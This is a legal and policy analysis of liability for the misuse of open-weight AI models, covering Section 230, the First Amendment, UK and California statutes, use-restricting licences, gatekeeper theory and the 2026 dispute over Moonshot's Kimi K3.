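An American host may have a defence even if the victim can prove everything else. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions. The Supreme Court could have clarified Section 230's scope in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh*, but it resolved both cases on the same ground and avoided the question, according to *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

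A repository has the best claim to Section 230's protection, since it stores files that other people upload. An inference host has a weaker claim because it runs the model that produces the harmful picture or text, so a victim can argue that the host helped to create it. A base developer sued over its own weights can hardly say that someone else provided them. If a compute provider never publishes anything, Section 230 might not apply to its conduct. Until courts decide these points, a deterrer cannot be sure that a state law will work against a repository.

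Developers may also invoke the US First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The nearest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke DVD copy protection, because the order targeted what the program did and not any ideas it expressed.

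Weights are harder to protect as expression than source code because almost nobody can read them, although researchers publish them partly so that others can study how a model works. A rule based on a model's demonstrated abilities, such as building working cyberattacks, would be easier to defend than one based on the opinions in its answers. American courts are especially suspicious of requirements to get official permission before publishing, so they would scrutinize a licensing system more strictly than a penalty for skipping a safety test.

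The First Amendment gives little protection to someone who publishes instructions in order to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help them. A fine-tuner who advertises a model for abuse would have similar difficulty using the First Amendment as a defense.

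A foreign developer may have no First Amendment objection, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations acting abroad have no rights under the amendment. Z.ai, for example, probably could not use it to contest a penalty for publishing weights from China. An American host could still argue that punishing it for distributing those weights violated its own rights.

### Statutes that choose a link

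A legislature can avoid much of this uncertainty by describing the conduct it wants to punish. The British Parliament targeted fine-tuners in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The definition includes electronic information, so it should cover a file of weights even if nobody has built an app around it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

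Abuse images made with AI were already illegal, but the government had found that the models offenders optimised to make them were not. Its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders training models on abuse imagery and selling those models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found one anonymous webpage linking to models of 128 named victims. The factsheet also states that the new offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A developer of a general image model does not commit the offence, even if the model can produce such images, because the developer did not make it for that purpose.

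Someone who possesses or supplies a prohibited model has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A repository that stores a user's file commits no offence, even if it had cause to suspect what the file was, as long as it did not know when it received the file and removes it promptly once it knows. An inference host that chooses a model and offers it to customers probably cannot use this storage rule, because it does more than store a user's file. If a company commits the offence, directors or managers who consented to it or deliberately ignored it can go to prison.

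The offence did not take effect when the Act became law on 29 April 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June, but in July the official text still listed this offence as not in force. The government sets the starting date by regulation. The offence would not cover the image-abuse case if the colleague is an adult. Britain has created parallel offences for tools that make fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) advises police on them.

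California's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, lets victims sue anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly assists the creation and disclosure of sexual deepfakes without consent. A legislative analysis explains that many deepfake websites operate anonymously or offshore, so the legislature extended liability to hosts, payment processors and others who help them.

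Under the most important provision, a victim or public prosecutor can send a supplier evidence that it is enabling a service whose primary purpose is to make sexual deepfakes. If the supplier does not take all necessary steps to stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it is knowingly or recklessly helping. This reverses the position in *Cox*, where more than 160,000 notices were not enough. The presumption could apply to an inference host or to a cloud company that rents machines to a "nudify" app, even if neither had encouraged anyone.

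A victim can choose damages of $1,500 to $50,000 for each work without proving the amount of the loss, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A public prosecutor can seek $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 with malice, so a supplier with 100 proven violations would owe at least $2.5 million. Most cloud companies would drop a small customer to avoid penalties this large.

The law does not apply to conduct that Section 230 protects, which may exempt many repositories. It also defines a deepfake service as a website, app or other service, and a downloadable file of weights may not count as one. The compute provider behind an abusive app could therefore be easier to punish in California than the repository that supplied the app's model, while in Britain the repository would be the more obvious target.

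In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill aimed mainly at developers. As introduced, it would classify AI systems as products and let victims and government lawyers sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A business that deployed a system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, which could include some fine-tuners. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

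| Link | Legal basis | State of mind required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | American negligence law | None beyond a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable misuse | Damages, and punitive damages for serious misconduct |
| Base developer | American product liability, if a free model counts as a product | Often none, if the product was defective | Damages |
| Fine-tuner | British offence, once in force | Making or adapting the model for child abuse images | Up to five years in prison, a fine, or both |
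| Fine-tuner who runs a deepfake service | California's AB 621 | Knowledge that the victim did not consent, which the law presumes | Up to $250,000 per work to a victim, or up to $50,000 per violation to a prosecutor, plus other damages |
| Repository host | British offence, once in force | Knowledge of what the file is, followed by a failure to remove it promptly | A fine, and prison for managers who consented |
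| Inference host or compute provider | California's AB 621 | Knowledge or recklessness, which the law presumes 30 days after adequate notice | The same as for the service it supplies |
| Any link | American aiding and abetting law | Conscious participation in the wrong | Damages or criminal punishment, depending on the wrong |

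## Whether a licence can pass responsibility to the user

A developer facing one of these claims may reply that its licence prohibited the crime. Suppose the base model's terms in the image-abuse case forbade sexual images of real people without their consent. The developer would then blame the fine-tuner and the user, who both broke those terms. Developers also make this argument to governments. When an American agency asked in 2024 whether open models could make AI less fair in areas such as health care and housing, Meta pointed to its Llama 2 policy, which bans certain high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley (2024) give this example in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* and doubt that such terms can do what developers say they do.

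### How a use-restricting licence works

A licence gives people permission to use something on stated conditions. Open-source software licences traditionally don't limit what people use the software for. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argues for adding such limits to AI licences. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) do this by listing prohibited uses and giving permission only to people who avoid them.

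A fine-tuner that publishes a new version of the model must include the original prohibitions in its licence to the next user. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) compared several of these licences and found this duty in all of them. The Chinese developer MiniMax uses a similar arrangement in its MiniMax Model License. A fine-tuner may add its own terms but must still comply with the original agreement, including a separate policy on prohibited uses.

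Most licences also contain a *disclaimer* stating that the developer won't pay for losses the model causes. Some also make the user indemnify the developer. The table compares a typical RAIL with the terms for Meta's Llama 4 and with Apache 2.0, a widely used permissive licence.

| Term | Typical RAIL | Llama 4 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A list in the licence | A separate policy that forms part of the licence | None |
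| Duties when sharing a modified version | Pass on the same prohibitions | Include the licence and display "Built with Llama" | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files |
| Commercial limit | Usually none | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission | None |
| Response to misuse | The developer may restrict use | Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model | None |
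| Who bears losses | Disclaimer | Disclaimer, plus an indemnity from the user | Disclaimer |

Ending a licence does not erase the file. Someone running Llama on a private computer would have to delete it voluntarily.

Several leading open models of 2026 have no list of prohibited uses. DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash use the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, according to 虎嗅网's *开源模型商业化转向* (2026), a Chinese comparison from August. Alibaba released the mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but wrote its own licence for the larger Qwen3.8-Max. A company with more than $50 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before it sells access to Qwen3.8-Max or builds a coding or office assistant on it. MiniMax M3's licence requires permission for commercial products that earn more than $20 million a year.

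These newer conditions are mainly about money. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. It tells users to obey the law but doesn't list any prohibited uses. A hacker who uses K3 to break into a company is already breaking the law, so the condition to obey it adds very little to the legal threat they face.

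### What the licence changes for each party

If a user agrees to a licence and breaks it, the developer may be able to sue for breach of contract, but it has little reason to. It gave the model away, so it may have lost nothing that a court can measure, and it would first have to find the user.

A contract usually creates rights and duties only for the people who make it, and the victim isn't one of them. Courts make an exception when the parties meant to give an outsider a right to sue, but a licence's general ban on harming other people would rarely be enough to show that intent.

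The same rule prevents the licence from protecting the developer against the victim. Moonshot's disclaimer covers "any claim, damages or other liability" connected with K3. Someone who downloads K3 may have accepted that disclaimer, but the colleague in the image-abuse case did not. Like two companies signing a contract, a developer and an anonymous downloader can't sign away a stranger's right to sue them.

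An indemnity also leaves the victim's claim in place. The developer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the user. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $1 million, and the developer has a one-in-fifty chance of finding the user, who has $50,000. The indemnity is then worth about $1,000, before legal fees. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that companies that run open models themselves may not get the indemnities that come with many hosted services. These companies may therefore be taking on more risk than they expect.

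The licence can still help the developer indirectly. A court might count the ban as a precaution that a careful developer would take. The ban could also make it harder to prove the intent that aiding and abetting requires. But under Hand's formula, a precaution matters because of the harm it prevents, so a ban that nobody enforces does not replace filtering data or testing the model.

A licence's list of banned uses can also help the victim, because it is evidence of what the developer foresaw. A developer that forbids sexual images of real people can hardly argue that it never imagined anyone would make them. This evidence is fairly weak when the developer has copied a standard list, and *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* found a lot of overlap between licences. A test showing that this particular model makes such images easily would be much stronger evidence. If courts treated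 the list as an admission of foresight, developers would delete it, even though they could still foresee the same misuse.

### Doubts about enforcement

Henderson and Lemley mainly object that developers might own nothing they can license. A software licence usually relies on copyright, which makes it unlawful to copy the software without permission. Copyright protects human expression, but not purely functional procedures. Model weights are numbers that a training process produces, so a court could decide that copyright doesn't cover them. People could then copy the weights without the developer's permission, and breaking a licence condition would not infringe copyright.

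The developer could still argue that the downloader made an ordinary contract. Some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright leaves free, because the contract would in effect recreate copyright. Other courts are more willing to enforce such terms. Even a valid contract binds only the people who dealt with the developer, and someone who gets the weights from a friend or an unofficial copy may never have agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley also consider American laws against hacking and against breaking copy protection, and conclude that they offer developers limited help.

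As of 2024, no developer was known to have sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, although some had suspended accounts. Image models such as Stable Diffusion were obvious test cases because many people were using them for abuse that their licences prohibited. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that misused open image models.

Enforcing these terms could also do harm. A developer could use them to stop a competitor from training a rival model, or to threaten a researcher who exposes a dangerous flaw. Henderson and Lemley therefore want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unlawful, though they accept that this would leave developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse. Britain's offence for tools that create child abuse images follows roughly this approach.

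The case for use-restricting licences is strongest when the user is a company with something to lose. Cooley advises businesses to check a model's licence before they deploy it, and a cautious legal department may obey a term that a court would not enforce. So a licence could discourage a company from, for example, using a general chatbot to make medical decisions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* presents licences as one tool among many, and acknowledges that an independent developer would struggle to enforce one against a large corporation. Enforcing one against an anonymous criminal would be even harder.

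### Whether the terms survive along the chain

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often licence terms carry over from models to the applications that use them. They collected records for 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face. They then searched for 9,112 popular models in code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and found 136,375 projects that actively used 6,999 of them. They used a program to compare the licences at each step.

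The team could compare licences for 362,424 links between a model and an application. Under the team's rules, 35.5% of these links violated the model's licence. In most of the violations, the model had a machine-learning licence, which often restricts use, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the terms in machine-learning licences carried over from model to application.

These figures probably overstate unlawful behaviour. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence. Only 1.1% of the same links were violations under an earlier research team's rules, and 3.2% were violations under those of a European Commission tool. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these older rules omit restrictions specific to AI. But many applications fetch the model from Hugging Face when they run, and a permissive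 licence on the application's code isn't necessarily meant to cover the model. A missing notice also doesn't mean that anyone used the model for a prohibited purpose.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) traces applications back through the model they use to its base model and training data. Tracing that far back matters because a fine-tuner may have dropped a restriction before the application's developer saw it. The study shows that someone who downloads an application will seldom find the model's restrictions alongside it. Carelessness seems to explain much of this, since the developers could have fixed 86.4% of the violations by choosing a different licence.

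Code searches can find missing licence text, but they can't show what people type into a model on their own computers. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that tracking which licences developers adopt had become much easier, but tools for checking whether users obey them were "severely lacking".

Information about a model's origin can get lost even when the companies involved are well known. In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a programming assistant, launched its Composer 2 model. After users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. Cursor's own training would then have used about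 three times as much computing as the original model, far more than the one-third of the original's computing that the EU uses as a sign that a modifier has become a provider.

K2.5's public licence required any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, or more than 100 million monthly users, to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Willison (2026) quotes the clause in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*. Moonshot didn't accuse Cursor of breaking it. Moonshot's statement, which Willison reproduced, congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through the inference host Fireworks under an "authorized commercial partnership". That agreement may have had different terms, so the episode doesn't prove a breach. But users of Composer 2 still had to discover its origin for themselves, even though Moonshot had a commercial interest in being credited. An anonymous fine-tuner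 has far less reason to tell users about a ban on abuse.

Licence terms are easier to pass on when each company has a contract with a customer it knows. The cloud company Databricks, for instance, has its own terms of use for customers who run Kimi models on its service. They forbid using the models to develop competing ones or removing Moonshot's notices. Databricks can close the account of a customer who breaks these terms.

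### Where the law gives a licence effect

Under EU rules, a developer can pass on some regulatory duties by keeping its model out of the EU. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a product for European customers. The developer is normally the model's provider and has a provider's duties under the AI Act. But under the European Commission's guidelines, the company that built the product becomes the provider if the developer has excluded the model from the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover both distribution and use, including use inside products meant for the EU. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a law firm's summary, notes that the guidelines don't explain how a developer should state the exclusion.

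MiniMax's video model H3 shows how uncertain it is whether a licence can pass responsibility to the user. Its open-weight licence excludes the EU, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. MiniMax's *Q&A About License* explains that the company can't ensure compliance once the weights leave its machines. It still sells access to H3 worldwide through an API, where it can apply safeguards, and it invites organisations in the excluded countries to apply for a licence to the weights. The Commission's guidelines treat offering a model through an API as one way of placing it on the EU market. If H3 counts as a general-purpose model, MiniMax is therefore probably still its provider in Europe. One commenter on the Q&A observed that nothing prevents people in the excluded countries from downloading the weights, and that only companies would comply.

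A developer can also lose an exemption by using a restrictive licence. The AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a European representative. All open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

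To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model, charge nothing for it, and let people use, modify and share it freely. The guidelines rule out licences that permit only research, require extra permission above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama 4 would therefore not qualify, because of its limit of 700 million users. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would probably not qualify either, because they require separate agreements from large companies.

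The guidelines allow "specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict usage" where a use would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A narrow ban on making child abuse images should pass this test, but a broad ban on "immoral" uses might not. A developer can include a safety clause that meets this test without losing the exemption, but the clause doesn't reduce the developer's other duties.

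California gives more direct support to one type of licence term. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to put hidden markers in their systems' output so that people can trace it. According to Henderson and Lemley, a developer that licenses such a system to another company must require it to keep the marking feature. If the developer learns that the company has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the company must stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights. But a downloaded copy will keep working if the company ignores the law.

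### How much credit a licence deserves

A deterrer deciding whether to reduce a developer's penalty should ask how much harm the licence was likely to prevent. A rough estimate is:

harm prevented = harm covered × chance of detection × chance that someone acts × share of the harm that acting stops

Suppose a model would cause $5 million of harm through an inference host and another $5 million on private computers. If the host detects 60% of the misuse, acts on 80% of what it detects, and stops half the harm when it acts, the licence's ban on misuse prevents $1.2 million of harm. If somebody detects 1% of the misuse on private computers, the developer acts on 10% of what is detected, and each action stops half the harm, the ban prevents $2,500. These figures are invented and leave out companies that obey the licence without being watched, but even a generous allowance for them would not make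 the ban a strong defence against deliberate crime.

The host should get most of the credit for the $1.2 million, because it does the monitoring. The developer deserves a share if it made the monitoring happen. Moonshot, for example, requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to K3. It could use that agreement to require them to screen for hacking and close the accounts of people who attempt it. The public licence doesn't mention such a requirement.

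A developer that wants credit for its licence should be able to produce records of the complaints it received, the licences it revoked, and the harmful derivatives it asked repositories to remove. The deterrer should not reduce the penalty if the developer has only the text of a prohibition. If the developer also received a detailed report of abuse and did nothing, the licence counts against it, because the developer had already identified that use as unacceptable.

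## Punishing those who can be reached

In the image-abuse case, the user and the fine-tuner are the most culpable parties. The deterrer may never learn their names, but the repository has an office in the deterrer's capital. Governments in this position often penalize the party they can find instead of the one that deserves it. That can be sensible, but only if the party they penalize can do something about the harm.

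### Why deterrers settle for the reachable

To collect a fine, a deterrer has to identify the offender, bring them under its authority, and find something to take. A rough estimate of what the offender can expect to pay is:

expected payment = chance of identification × chance of jurisdiction × the smaller of the fine and the offender's assets

Suppose the fine for distributing an abuse model is $1 million. The fine-tuner has $20,000. The deterrer has a 2% chance of identifying them and, if it does, a 25% chance of finding that they live somewhere it can enforce the fine, so their expected payment is $100. If the deterrer has a 95% chance of proving its case against a local repository with enough assets to pay, the repository's expected payment is $950,000. Raising the fine to $10 million makes no difference to the fine-tuner, who couldn't pay the smaller one. Lawyers call such a person *judgment-proof*.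 Prison can deter someone who has no money, but only if the police can identify them.

The $950,000 shows that the deterrer can get the repository's attention. It doesn't show that the repository can prevent the abuse.

### When a bystander makes a good gatekeeper

The legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of a wrong but could prevent it. Examples include accountants whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper prevents the wrong by withholding its cooperation, as when an accountant refuses to sign false accounts. Kraakman thought this kind of liability made sense under four conditions:

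- The wrong is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
- Gatekeepers don't already have enough reason to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The image-abuse case meets the condition about penalties, since the fine-tuner expects to lose only $100. The other conditions depend on the link.

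| Link | Its own reasons to prevent misuse | Its power to stop a determined wrongdoer | What it could detect at reasonable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Some, because a scandal can hurt its business | Strong before release if no comparable model is public, and very weak afterwards | Dangerous abilities in its own model, but not what downloaders do |
| Honest fine-tuner | Few, if it gives its version away | It can decline to share a dangerous version | Safeguards that its own changes weakened |
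| Repository host | Some, but a large catalogue attracts users | It can remove its copy, but other sites may have the file | Abuse that uploaders advertise or victims report |
| Inference host | Some, but misusers may be paying customers | Strong on its own machines | Suspicious requests and accounts |
| Compute provider | Few, unless a customer attracts official attention | Strong for large training runs, weak for small fine-tunes | Who its customers are, but seldom what they are doing |

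The inference host comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Its main weakness is that a user can move an open model to a private computer. The base developer is a good gatekeeper only while it is deciding whether to publish the model.

Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", who turn wrongdoers away, from "chaperones", who can monitor a continuing relationship and step in. A repository is mostly a bouncer because it cannot see what users do with a model after they download it, while an inference host can be a chaperone. A law that expected a repository to supervise users as an inference host does would punish it for failing to do something it cannot do.

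### Punishing whoever controls the wrongdoer

Kraakman's gatekeeper is usually penalized for failing in its own duty. Daryl Levinson's defence of group sanctions goes further by letting the state punish innocent members for what another member did. *Collective sanctions widely realized*, an article on the practice, quotes his argument that group members may be in "an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals".

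The state often can't tell which member of a group did wrong, but the other members may know, and they can put pressure on the wrongdoer that the state can't. Threatening the whole group gives them a reason to use that knowledge and pressure. Levinson's argument doesn't depend on the other members sharing the guilt. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* says that most functional explanations of ancient collective liability treat it as deterrence that the state delegates to the group. But it finds that modern explanations of this kind account for only a small subset of the collective punishments that Athens imposed.

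Levinson's reasoning applies well to an AI company and its staff. The company chooses its engineers, can inspect their work and can dismiss them, so a fine on the company gives managers a reason to stop an engineer from skipping a safety test. The reasoning applies less well to a cloud company and its business customers, and hardly at all to a base developer, which can't monitor an anonymous downloader.

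Many people also consider such sanctions unfair. The same article quotes the law professor George Fletcher, who objects that even collective guilt wouldn't justify collective punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, some critics reject the idea of collective responsibility altogether because they think it violates principles of individual responsibility and fairness. Levinson's approach avoids blaming innocent people, but they still bear the sanctions.

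Enforcers may also underestimate the harm to the innocent. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), who aim to explain collective punishment rather than recommend it, conclude that enforcers discount or ignore this harm even when they sincerely want to deter wrongdoing. Suppose ten firms share a hosting account, one of them used it to build a malicious model, and an agency would have to spend $2 million to find out which one. If the agency instead fines all ten firms $1 million each, it is certain to punish the culprit and spends nothing on detection, but it also takes $9 million from innocent firms. The money goes to the treasury, so society as a whole doesn't lose $9 million, but the nine firms do. An agency that considers only its own budget will prefer the group fine.

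Dillbary and Miceli also find that self-interest and bigotry motivate many collective sanctions. That is a reason to be cautious about any penalty that covers AI developers from one country regardless of what each did.

Using reachability to choose among parties that have each breached a duty of their own is fairer and fits Gewirth's limit on deterrence.

### The Kimi K3 dispute

In July 2026, the American government was angry with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer it couldn't easily punish. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures placed it within one generation of the American frontier.

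Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made two accusations against Moonshot between those dates. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used such chips in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused Moonshot of *distilling* Anthropic's Fable model, or training its own model on Fable's answers. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) adds that Kratsios accepted legitimate distillation but objected to covert theft. He alleged that Moonshot had run a platform for large-scale distillation and switched its access methods to avoid detection.

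Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubted the charge because, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher model. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) noted in late July that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the separate accusation about chips.

By 24 July, Uren (2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*) thought the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. Moonshot published K3's weights three days later. The threat gave it little reason to withhold them, because the accusations concerned how Moonshot had trained the model. Keeping the weights private wouldn't have undone the alleged offence, and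 nobody had offered to drop the accusations in return.

### Whom the proposed measures would have hit

Most of the measures officials considered would have applied to American companies. The International Trade Commission, listed in the table, is an American agency that investigates unfair import practices. Just Security proposed using it instead of national security powers.

| Measure | Who would have to act differently | What it could affect |
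|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers of American goods and technology | Moonshot's chips, software and equipment |
| Sanctions under emergency economic powers | American hosts, customers and banks | Payments to Moonshot and contracts with it |
| Export-style controls on what American companies buy or use | American hosts and users | Use of K3 in the United States |
| Ban on use in government systems | Government agencies and their suppliers | Sales of products built on K3 |
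| Warning letters, disclosure rules and hostile hearings | American businesses | Their willingness to use Chinese models |
| Trade commission case | Importers, if the commission found infringement | Entry of the infringing product |

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would have restricted what others could send to it, but wouldn't by itself have stopped an American from downloading K3. The government needed a rule that applied to Americans to do that. Just Security called the idea of using export controls on imports "puzzling".

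Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have been a more direct way to make American hosts liable. Anyone who wilfully violates them can go to prison for up to 20 years. But the Act doesn't let the president block imports of "information or informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they halted an attempt to ban TikTok. Courts haven't decided whether the exception covers model weights. An order against paying Moonshot would be easier to defend than one against possessing its model weights.

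The trade commission has a similar problem with downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that its authority covers physical articles, not digital data sent electronically. A company that says its technology was stolen might do better in an ordinary court.

Moonshot's commercial plans made American hosts more useful targets. Moonshot was in talks with American cloud companies about sharing revenue, and its licence already required large companies to sign an agreement before selling access to K3. A cloud company that pays Moonshot can stop paying, or make payment conditional on safety tests. This is the kind of influence over the wrongdoer that Levinson has in mind. A firm that downloads the weights for its own use has no such influence, so punishing it would affect Moonshot only by reducing the number of people who use K3.

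The companies that would have borne the cost objected quickly. In a letter to the administration, 179 AI companies urged it not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. The signatories accepted "proportionate safeguards", but they had interests of their own, since many American companies use cheap Chinese models. Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot and makes the model that Moonshot had allegedly copied, didn't sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation by companies based in authoritarian states, as well as safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also argued that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that the campaign went too far if it meant exempting open models from safety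 requirements.

### Theft is a different complaint from danger

The government's stated case against Moonshot was mostly about theft and smuggling. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* points out that the misconduct the government described involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not open weights themselves.

This affects what a penalty can deter. If Moonshot had trained an identical model on its own data with lawfully acquired chips, K3 would be just as useful to a hacker, but the government's complaint would disappear. If Moonshot had distilled a harmless translation program, the complaint would remain even though there would be no danger to prevent. A penalty for distillation gives developers a reason to stop distilling or to hide it better, but no reason to test for hacking ability or to withhold a dangerous model.

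The two complaints overlap, because a developer that can't copy a stronger model or obtain the best chips may take longer to reach a dangerous level of ability. Just Security proposes dealing with danger directly, by requiring models from any country to be tested for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control before they can enter the American market. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, has already done a preliminary analysis of K3. China requires its own review, mainly of political content, before a developer can offer a model to the Chinese public. Making market access conditional on safety tests would be a better deterrent than a ban because a developer could meet the condition by behaving well, although it wouldn't affect copies already on private computers.

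### What the government did

The US government had already shown some reluctance to act. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List by June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By September it had also decided against banning Chinese open models, according to Mozilla. So whom a government can reach depends on what it is willing to risk as well as on its legal powers.

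The administration acted on chips in November. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* identifies them as the Singapore-based Megaspeed, which was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities. One of these was Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List*. Moonshot wasn't among the seven, but it dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia after a new American rule that month restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

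The dispute has deprived Moonshot of a source of computing power but has not removed anything it had released. K3's weights are still public, and in early December a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led all open-weight models on Raschka's index. The rule on remote access also applies to Chinese companies that nobody has accused of distillation, so it mainly restricts supply and gives companies little indication of which conduct to avoid.

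### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer who advised on sanctions and export controls, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

His article opens with a case in which the government could reach the developer. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The order took effect because Anthropic controlled the machines that ran the models. It also cut off many people who posed no danger,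 including Americans.

No equivalent order could have switched off K3. American export rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, and even a rule that covered published weights couldn't retrieve them. A control on the weights themselves therefore has to apply before publication and come from a government with authority over the developer, which for Moonshot is China's. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open weights.

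The American government has that authority over American developers, but using it could be self-defeating. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development probably couldn't slow Chinese progress and would shift global adoption of open AI toward Chinese models.

The US government can also restrict what a foreign developer still needs after a release, such as chips for its next model and access to American models and cloud companies. These restrictions would affect the developer's future work, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who already has the weights and a suitable computer.

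### A law that looks for someone within reach

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) provides for finding a party who can be reached. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the original releases of K3 and GLM-5.3 should fall under the older rules.

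The manufacturer is the first party the victim can sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, liability extends to a *fulfilment service provider*, a business that handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch for someone else's goods. Because these services are for physical goods, this last rule will seldom help someone harmed by a downloaded model.

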